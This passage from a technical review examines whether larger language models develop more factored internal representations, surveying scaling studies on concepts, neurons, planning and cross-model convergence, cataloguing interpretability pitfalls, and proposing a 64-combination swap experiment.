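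The metric also got worse late in training. It stayed low for most of Steerling-8B's pretraining, then rose sharply in the final third, a change Madsen and colleagues describe as entanglement of the known and unknown parts. It was 1.91 at the end of pretraining, fell to 1.55 after a further stage with a revised recipe, and rose to 2.86 when they trained the model to follow instructions. They attribute the pretraining rise to heavy masking and the model's growing reliance on its own concept predictions. Neither problem had appeared in their small trial runs, so the smooth trend in small models did not predict the rise in the large one.

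The metric uses covariance rather than correlation, so it can fall simply because *k̂* or *û* shrinks. Model size drives most of the improvement, so width could account for part of it.

The bigger limitation is that training directly rewarded three of the four properties. The trends show that a developer can impose this structure and that it mostly holds up as models grow, but not that it arises spontaneously. Concept alignment is the exception, since no penalty tied a concept's direction to particular tokens. It improved mainly with more data, and in the next-token family the number of parameters made almost no difference. Even this result depends on labels, because the model had to learn the concepts before their directions could promote fitting tokens.

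The scaling study has no unconstrained control for these metrics, which require a concept module that plain models lack. Madsen and colleagues used the plain families only to compare how well the models predict text. They could have frozen a plain model of each size, trained a concept module on top of it and measured the same four properties. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether plain models become more structured with size, less structured or neither.

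The concept library is the same at every model size, so the module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million and about 4% in one with eight billion. Some of the improvement may come from the module taking up a smaller share of larger models. The concepts also mostly describe the topics of passages, and separating known topics from everything else is very different from separating perception, task and causal structure.

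### Neurons that recur across models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found the structure in ordinary models without concept labels. They looked for neurons that recur in independently trained networks. They ran pairs of language models of similar size but from different families on about 10 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They matched two neurons if each was the other's most correlated neuron.

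The language models ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and the vision models from about 80 million to five billion. In both, the number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no trend with size.

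The matched neurons also became more selective as models grew. In language models, each one promoted a narrower set of tokens. In vision models, GPT-5.4 more often judged that the images that most strongly activated a neuron had a single feature in common. The unmatched neurons stayed unselective in language models and became less selective in vision models.

Dravid and colleagues explain this as the best use of a limited capacity for isolating features in single neurons. They assume that this capacity is proportional to the number of neurons *N*, and that the features a model could represent have importance *r*⁻ᵝ, where *r* is a feature's rank and *β* is greater than 1. Isolating a feature more cleanly brings diminishing returns. The best allocation then gives the most important features clean neurons of their own, up to a rank that grows as *N*^(1/*β*), and leaves the rest mixed. The measured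 exponents correspond to a *β* between about 1.4 and 2.

If this is right, scale increases both the number of cleanly separated features and the amount of mixing. Whether a larger model is more factored then depends on whether we measure the number of clean features or their share of the total. The method also can't detect features that lie along combinations of neurons, so some apparently mixed neurons may belong to cleanly separated subspaces.

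The Pythia models in this study were all trained on the same data for the same number of tokens. The matched neurons in the larger models still shifted towards specialised material such as code and mathematics, so exposure to more of this text can't explain the shift.

One matched neuron picked out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Training another model on the files it selected worked about as well as training on the true JavaScript files. These results show how specific the neuron is, but not what the model uses it for.

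### Planning for a later word

The comparison across model sizes with the best interventions is about planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model needs to represent "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a".

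All five models were right at least 80% of the time when the answer was "a". When it was "an", the two smallest models always chose "a", the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models did better, and only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80%. The smaller models could sometimes work out the later word but still chose the wrong word before it. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate the answer but produced "are 1 dog".

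To find what the models had planned, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which break down part of each layer's computation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that represented the later word, such as "accountant", while the model was still choosing the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely in sentences where the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where it had been wrong. Multiplying random features didn't help, though setting random features to zero occasionally did harm.

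The boost also worked in the 4-billion and 8-billion models. When these models failed, they had far fewer planning features active than when they succeeded, while the 14-billion model had many in both cases. Part of the apparent jump at 14 billion therefore comes from the scoring rule, which gives credit only when "an" beats "a", even though features pushing towards "an" already exist in models that usually favour "a". The two smallest models seldom had any such features active, so there may be a real threshold between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but five sizes from one family are too few to be sure.

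Planning over a longer stretch was much weaker. Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so the models had chosen a rhyme without planning the words before it.

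This is good evidence that a useful internal structure grows with size, but it doesn't measure separation. Hanna and Ameisen show that a later word affects an earlier one, but they don't test whether the model could swap the plan while leaving everything else unchanged. They also found that models handle articles and couplets through different mechanisms, and expect planning abilities to develop piecemeal, which is closer to the fractured picture than to a single reusable planner.

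### One concept in several languages

Hanna and Ameisen also tested a Spanish version of the task, with "el" and "la" instead of "a" and "an". The planning features responded to the later word in English, which suggests that the model keeps the concept partly separate from the language it is writing in.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models share a greater proportion of their features between languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion that a smaller model did. When researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and led to a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

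If a model stores the concept of largeness once and the language separately, an edit to that concept developed in English should work in French too. More sharing would also mean less fracture, so this result is relevant to both halves of the dispute. But it comes from only two models, and counting shared features doesn't show whether the features for language and content lie in separate subspaces.

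The two models may also have seen different mixtures of languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports on models trained with different proportions of English. Shared representations formed even when no language dominated the data, so they don't depend on English text serving as a hub. But the mixture did affect the representations, so it could explain some of the difference between Claude 3.5 Haiku and the smaller model. The researchers could also change a model's output language by altering a small set of language features in the final layers, as a factored representation should allow.

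### Do large models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision models and language models grow, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. They suggested that all such models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, scale may lead every network to the same well-organised representation.

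The usual test runs images through a vision model and their captions through a language model, then compares how the two models' representations are arranged. One score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other. Another measures how many of an item's *k* nearest neighbours are the same in both models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that width inflates CKA. For two sets of unrelated random vectors of width *d*, compared on *n* items, the score is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 items, that is 0.09 at width 100 and 0.49 at width 1,000. Depth also inflates the reported similarity, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Width biases results in favor of larger models both in studies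 of separation, where it makes subspaces within one model look more distinct, and in comparisons between models, where it makes two models look more alike.

Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores by shuffling the captions many times and measuring how high the best match gets by chance. A score *s* becomes (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or zero if *s* is below *τ*, where *τ* is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models' representations are increasingly alike in which items are near each other, but not in the distances between items.

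*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more items and found that the models agreed less about neighbours. With 1,024 items, the models shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million, they shared 0.8%. In a small collection, two models may both pick a car as the neighbour of another car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make. Agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, so the models do share coarse categories. Agreement also improved with stronger language models, but this improvement levelled off among recent ones.

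*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) suggests separating which items a model relates to each other from how far apart it puts them, because the scores mix the two. To study the relations across a whole collection, the paper compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the items, and finds that these converge too.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputes parts of all these re-tests. About 88% of the links that two such trees share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the neighbour test. The collapse that Koepke and colleagues found comes at least partly from testing ever smaller distances. The correction for searching over layers can itself remove or reverse a trend. For one family of language models, it turned a correlation with size of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues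 compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry is still an open question.

Convergence wouldn't show that models factor, because two networks could converge on the same entangled representation and score perfectly on all these tests. The distances between items could in principle reveal factoring, since a factored code puts a red cube closer to a blue cube than to a blue ball, while a joint code with one slot per combination puts all three equally far apart. But these tests use everyday images and captions, which don't vary one attribute at a time.

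### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the main size comparisons, including those from earlier sections. The last column shows whether researchers altered activations at more than one model size, since only that can show how models' use of a structure changes with size.

| Study | Models and sizes | Property measured | Result with size | Intervention at several sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
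| Shai and colleagues | Transformers of width 120 and 480 | Number of dimensions used | Near the factored count at both widths | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 27B | Country carried independently of the question | Clearer at 27B | Yes |
| Li, Campbell and colleagues | Gemma 3, 4B to 27B | Whether one vector carries the task | Counting tasks failed at all three sizes | Yes |
| Zhong and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Readability of a proof's graph | Rises, mainly from 4B | No, only at 4B |
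| Madsen and colleagues | Their own models, up to 8B | Four metrics of trained-in concepts | Improves, but independence worsens late in the 8B run | No |
| Dravid and colleagues | Language models to 30B, vision models to 5B | Number and selectivity of recurring neurons | More of them and more selective, but a smaller share | No |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Features for a planned word | Grows, reliable for articles at 14B | Yes |
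| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model | Share of features common to several languages | More than doubles | No |
| Gröger and colleagues | 204 pairs of vision and language models | Similarity between models | Holds for neighbours, disputed for distances | No |

Although several useful properties grow with model size, none of these studies measures the overlap between subspaces for perception, task and causal structure at even two sizes, let alone against a covariance-matched baseline. The closest evidence comes from Gemma 2, where the larger model more clearly separates its representation of a country from that of the question about it.

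Accuracy is a confound in that comparison and most of the others, because a model that can't do a task is less likely to show the structure the task requires. Comparing models on problems they all solve would help, though it restricts the test to easy problems.

Larger models are often also trained on more or better data. Madsen and colleagues found that some of their metrics respond to the number of parameters and others to the number of training tokens, so when a comparison changes both at once, an effect of data can be mistaken for an effect of size. The experiments with mixed images and text suggested that the kind of data matters too. Few model families control for training data as well as Pythia does.

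Distillation, in which developers train a small model partly on the outputs of a larger one, could bias the trend in either direction. The small model might acquire some of the larger model's structure, which would make size look less important, or it might reproduce the answers without the structure behind them, which would exaggerate the effect of size. Comparing models within a family therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size if the smaller ones are distilled and the largest isn't.

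### Beyond the models tested

Apart from the similarity tests, the largest model of known size in the table has about 30 billion parameters, and nobody altered its activations. The largest that researchers intervened on has 27 billion. Researchers have moved tasks between prompts in a model with 70 billion parameters, but that doesn't show whether separation increases with size. Hanna and Ameisen could test only the answers of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, because the transcoders they used don't cover models above 14 billion.

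No public series of frontier models differs only in size, and outsiders usually can't read or alter the activations of these models. Anthropic's experiments on the J-space of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that a developer can do this kind of work on a much more capable model, but the experiments mainly covered one model and didn't establish a trend. Extrapolating from small models is also risky, as the late entanglement in Steerling-8B showed. Training Steerling-8B to follow instructions made the entanglement worse, and companies give their frontier models far more post-training.

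## What would confirm or refute the claim

To confirm that large models have factored representations, researchers would have to show more than the presence of the right information. The table lists five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, using the colour of the cube as an example.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the colour off the activations | The model has lost the colour | The model may not use it, or may store it jointly with shape |
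| A method without colour labels finds a subspace that tracks colour | The researcher's labels created the structure | The model may not use the subspace |
| Swapping the subspace changes the answer from "red" to "blue" | The subspace has no effect on the answer | The swap may also change the shape or the task |
| Nothing else about the model's behaviour changes | The subspace also carries other properties | The edit may work only on the combinations used to find it |
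| The same edit works on new combinations | Each combination has its own code | Other models, or other sizes, may differ |

Researchers often use labels to find a subspace and then swap it, which skips the second row. All of these tests can also give false positives, and any decisive experiment should account for the known ways this happens.

### Probes that learn the task

A probe can score well by memorising. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that learns to answer "verb" whenever it sees the activation for "walk", without detecting anything about grammar.

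*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes checking a probe by training another of the same kind on a control task, in which every word has a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that were about equally accurate on the real task.

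Selectivity is an imperfect measure too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random labels, so it looked unselective. But the random labels depend only on the word being read, which the activations encode, so the probe could find the information for the control task there. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that a control task gives "love" a single label, although it can be a noun or a verb in real text, so memorising works better on the control than on language.

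Low selectivity is therefore a warning, but it doesn't show whether the model encodes a property. Testing the probe on words or objects absent from its training data is more informative, because the probe can't have memorised them.

### Patches that open an unused path

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swapping a subspace can produce exactly the expected change through a path that the model doesn't normally use. A successful swap can therefore be misleading, even though swapping seems safer than probing because it changes what the model does.

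Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. It copies its input *x* into the first and third units, which gives (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output is therefore always *x*. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it if it weren't always zero.

Suppose we run the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and on 3, which gives (3, 0, 3). We then patch from the second run into the first along the direction halfway between the first two units. The runs differ along this direction because their first units differ, so the patch adds 1 to each of the first two units. This gives (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patch makes the direction appear to carry *x* to the output, although the third unit actually carries it and hasn't changed.

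The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, the model fills in "Mary", partly by tracking the order of the names. They swapped activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much the model's preference for the correct name fell.

Copying all the activity in the feedforward part of layer 8 raised the preference by 8%, but copying it along a single direction reduced the preference by 46.7%. An effect that appears in part of a layer but not in the whole layer is suspicious. This part of the network compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect the output. When the researchers removed the portion of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

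A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. It reduced the preference by 140.7% before the correction and 127.5% after. A reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. Makelov and colleagues argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to this illusion, which is reassuring for the colour patch. They also acknowledge that the distinction between real and illusory directions in the three-unit network depends on the choice of axes.

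Counting side effects might not reveal the problem, since the patch in the three-unit network gives exactly the right output. Researchers also need to compare each subspace swap with a swap of the whole component, and check that the patched activations resemble ones the model produces without patching.

### Plausible features from random networks

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, so they seem to avoid the risk of finding only what the labels specify. However, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual automatic scores don't distinguish a trained network's features from a random network's. A likely reason is that a random network still gives similar activations to similar inputs, so a feature can correspond to a recognisable kind of text even though the network has learned nothing about it.

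The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in those weights. With about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across autoencoders. They recommend treating such a set of features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of what the model uses.

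Most features may also have little effect on the output. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared autoencoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the largest with 64 times as many features as the smallest. The number of features active often enough to count rose from 15,973 to 249,566, but the number whose estimated influence on the output passed a fixed threshold rose only from 328 to 1,427.

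Sarkar and Deka also report 328 influential features in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. As they point out, the counts match because they set each model's threshold so that 2% of 16,384 features would pass. The match is therefore not evidence that the structure is independent of scale, and testing that would require a measure whose result isn't fixed in advance. Applying the larger model's threshold to the smaller one gave 336 features, which is better evidence that influence is similarly distributed in the two models, though only for one layer of each.

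### Any algorithm in almost any network

Many swapping experiments rest on causal abstraction, a theory set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). A researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables, such as the cube's colour and whether it has support, and looks for a mapping between these variables and the network's activations. If changing the activations for a variable always has the effect the algorithm predicts, the network counts as implementing the algorithm. The usual search method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps some of the rotated coordinates.

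A rotation is a linear mapping, but the theory also allows nonlinear ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any invertible mapping is allowed, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that solves it. The proof mainly requires that different inputs produce different activations at each layer, that some activation at each layer leads to each possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps.

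The experiment can succeed whether or not the network has a separate code for colour because, roughly, the mapping can do the computation itself. If each picture produces a unique activation, a flexible enough mapping can identify the picture, look up its colour and, after a swap, choose an activation that makes the network output "blue".

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the experiments also tested untrained ones. On the task with Mary and John, flexible mappings matched an algorithm almost perfectly to untrained Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. But linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn some of the task.

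Sutter and colleagues also found that the flexible mapping failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. Testing on new combinations is therefore essential, because it can expose a mapping that has memorised its examples.

Restricting the search to linear mappings is reasonable because the claim is about subspaces. But if the search fails, the model may still store the parts separately in a nonlinear form.

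### Features that look separate but have shared effects

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether features that look separate can also be changed separately. Its 382,459 training sentences came from a grammar that controlled four properties: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and subject area (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

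They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations. In some runs they made two of the properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often, to test whether the autoencoders would fail to separate them.

By the usual measures, the features were well separated. Most responded to only one property, and simple classifiers could recover all four properties from them. The main flaw was that each property was typically spread over about ten features. The original activations were less well separated, but linear probes identified the properties better than the autoencoders did until the correlation between properties reached 0.9.

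The researchers then steered the models. For each value of a property, such as positive sentiment, they took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes on the final layer measured how the odds of every value changed. The selectivity of a steered feature (a different measure from the selectivity of a probe) is

selectivity = |change in the target value| / sum of |changes in the values of other properties|.

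A score of 1 means that the side effects add up to as much as the intended effect. The table gives the averages.

| Type of autoencoder | Correlation in its training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

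Steering usually raised the odds of the target, but in every row the combined side effects were, on average, larger than the intended effect. The best single feature reached 1.29. The larger model did not do consistently better, but these models come from different families, so comparing them can't show a trend with size.

The scores look worse than they are because the formula counts each value separately. It compares the effect on positive sentiment with the total effect on eight other values (two voices, two tenses and four subject areas), and a shift from past to present counts twice, once for each tense. At a selectivity of 0.25, the side effects total four times the intended effect, or an average of half the intended effect for each of the eight values, so the edit is still far from clean.

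Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (*R*² between 0.98 and 1.00). Mueller and colleagues take this to mean that the features operate in separate subspaces but still affect several properties each. Additivity alone doesn't establish that the subspaces are separate. If the later layers respond roughly linearly to the edits, the effects of any two edits will add up, even if both edits are along the same direction. The result does show that interactions between features don't explain the side effects.

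The experiment also does not show whether the problem lies in the models or the autoencoders. A model could have a clean subspace for tense that the best-correlated feature only partly captures. Features that detect a property in the input may also differ from those that control it in the output, as earlier work cited in the paper found. Setting a feature to five times its maximum may also push the activations far outside their normal range. The sentences are much simpler than ordinary text. All four properties belong to the content or grammar of a sentence, so the study does not test whether models represent perception, tasks and causal structure separately.

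Even so, the study shows that cleanly separated features are poor evidence that an edit will change only its target. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore tests whether a method can isolate and change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For instance, an edit to the country that a model assigns to Paris should not change the language it assigns to the city.

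RAVEL compared five families of methods on Llama 2 7B, and the best was a version of distributed alignment search trained on several objectives at once. Some attributes were more entangled than others. Separated representations emerged across the layers, so testing only one layer could miss them. Like the sentence study, RAVEL mostly concerns separation within a domain.

### Finding subspaces without labels

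*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) describes a way to find subspaces without labels that specify which ones to look for. The method rotates the activation space, divides it into subspaces and adjusts the rotation until each activation is as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each subspace.

Suppose the pictures show three colours and three shapes. If the activation space is divided correctly, the activations gather around three points in the colour subspace and three in the shape subspace, so every activation has a close neighbour in both. If a subspace mixes colour with shape, the activations in it spread over nine points, so neighbours are usually further away. The method starts with many small subspaces and merges any two that still share too much information.

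In a toy network that packed two independent groups of 20 features into 12 dimensions, the method recovered both groups almost perfectly. The researchers also tested it on GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had established what information certain parts of the network pass on. They changed one piece of information at a time and measured how concentrated the effect of patching was in one subspace, on a scale where 0 means spread evenly. The method averaged 0.71 over five tests, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random rotation. But in two of the tests, the best alternative concentrated the uncorrected effect more than the method did.

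The method only rotates the space before dividing it, so it always returns subspaces at right angles. The right angles are an assumption of the method and can't count as a finding. Its evidence for factoring comes from the patching tests.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divide the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 regions and give each region its own ten-dimensional subspace, instead of assuming that one set of subspaces works everywhere. One region might hold activations for films, with directions for different genres. Their method located information better than sparse autoencoders did, and on five of eight tasks it beat a strong method that uses labels.

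Local subspaces could be evidence against factoring. If the direction from red to blue differs from region to region, the model's code for colour is fractured. But separate local subspaces could also each contain the same direction. Comparing the directions for one property across regions would distinguish these cases.

### A test with 64 combinations

A direct test would vary perception, task and causal structure independently in one experiment. As an illustration, suppose every picture shows a cube resting on a block, with a string attached to it from above. The experiment combines four options of each kind:

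- **Visual attributes:** the cube is red, blue, green or yellow.
- **Instructions:** name the colour of the cube; say whether it falls if someone takes the block away; say whether it falls if someone cuts the string; or name its colour only if taking the block away makes it fall, and otherwise answer "nothing".
- **Causal structures:** only the block holds the cube up; only the string does; either is enough by itself; or the cube needs both.

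Only the text specifies which causal structure applies, so a model can't infer it from the picture. The answers to the two questions about falling distinguish all four structures. For example, if either support is enough, the cube stays up in both cases, and if the cube needs both supports, it falls in both cases.

Three factors with four values each make 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. A joint code for them would take 63 dimensions, while a factored code would take 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Researchers would use only 48 of the combinations to choose the layer and search for the three subspaces. They would then test the subspaces on the other 16.

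Researchers could choose the 16 held-out combinations so that every pair of options, such as "red" with "name the colour", occurs once among them and three times among the rest. The model would then be tested on new combinations of familiar pairs. A harder test would hold out four whole pairs of colour and instruction, each with all four causal structures. A model that stored colour and instruction jointly could pass the first test but should fail the second.

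The researchers would then swap one subspace at a time at the last token before the answer, because both the picture and the question are available there. At the image tokens, the order of the input alone can guarantee separation.

If the colour subspace is swapped in from a run with a blue cube, the model should answer "blue" when asked for the colour. That change is intended, whereas a different answer about whether the cube falls would be unintended. When the instruction is swapped, the model should follow the new instruction but apply it to the original colour and causal structure. The run that supplies the instruction should have a different colour and causal structure, so that any leak of either can be detected.

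Suppose 90% of the intended changes occur and only 5% of the answers that should stay the same are altered. That would be strong evidence for separate subspaces, provided the illusions described above have been ruled out. If 90% of the intended changes occur but 60% of the other answers change too, the subspace carries much else besides colour. A study that counted only intended changes would report 90% in both cases.

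Swapping a random subspace in which the activations vary just as much would probably change some answers too. If it changes 4% of them, a rate of 5% is only slightly above that baseline. The researchers should also report how swapping each factor affects each of the others, because an average of 5% across the six combinations could mean 30% for one and zero for the rest.

Success on this test would show only that the model has a separate code for a stated rule, which it could apply by logical deduction. To check whether the code represents causal structure more generally, the researchers could replace the rule with examples of what happened when someone removed the block or cut the string. If it does, a subspace found with stated rules should also work with rules the model has inferred from examples.

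### Repeating it at several sizes

Researchers would repeat the test in one family of models that share a design and training data, at four or five sizes and preferably with several random starting points at each size. The models should learn from text and images together from the start. The Pythia models share training data but handle only text, so someone might have to train a new family.

Models of every size should answer the questions correctly before any swap. Measurements of overlap between subspaces would need a baseline matched to the activations at each size, since subspaces in wider models look more orthogonal by default.

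Researchers should run the whole procedure, including the search for subspaces, on an untrained copy of each model. If the swaps work almost as well there, their success comes from the search method rather than from what the model learned in training. Weight sweeps could also be useful, but they test how the parameters are organised rather than how the activations are.

The researchers should decide in advance how to interpret the results. The percentages in the table are examples. They refer to the held-out combinations unless marked otherwise.

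| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Intended changes stay near 90%, while unintended ones fall from 40% in the smallest model to 5% in the largest | Factoring that grows with scale |
| Intended changes are near 90% and unintended ones near 5% at every size | Separation that doesn't depend on scale, at least in this range |
| Intended changes are near 90%, but unintended ones stay near 60% or rise | Entanglement |
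| Swaps work on the 48 combinations but not on the 16 | Joint or fractured codes, or a search that memorised its examples |
| Intended changes are rare at every size | Inconclusive, because the search may have missed the subspaces |
| Untrained models do nearly as well as trained ones | Inconclusive, because the method produces the result |

Factoring counts as growing with scale only if, as models get larger, unintended changes fall by more than they do for random swaps. Evidence for entanglement should also hold up with more than one method of finding subspaces, including one that doesn't use labels, because a poorly chosen subspace can cause side effects even in a perfectly factored model.

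Some factors might also separate while others don't. For example, swapping the colour might leave everything else unchanged at every model size, while swapping the instruction also changes the causal structure, because the instruction and the causal structure are both given as text and concern what happens to the cube. The claim that all three domains separate would then be false for that model family, even though perception separated from the other two.
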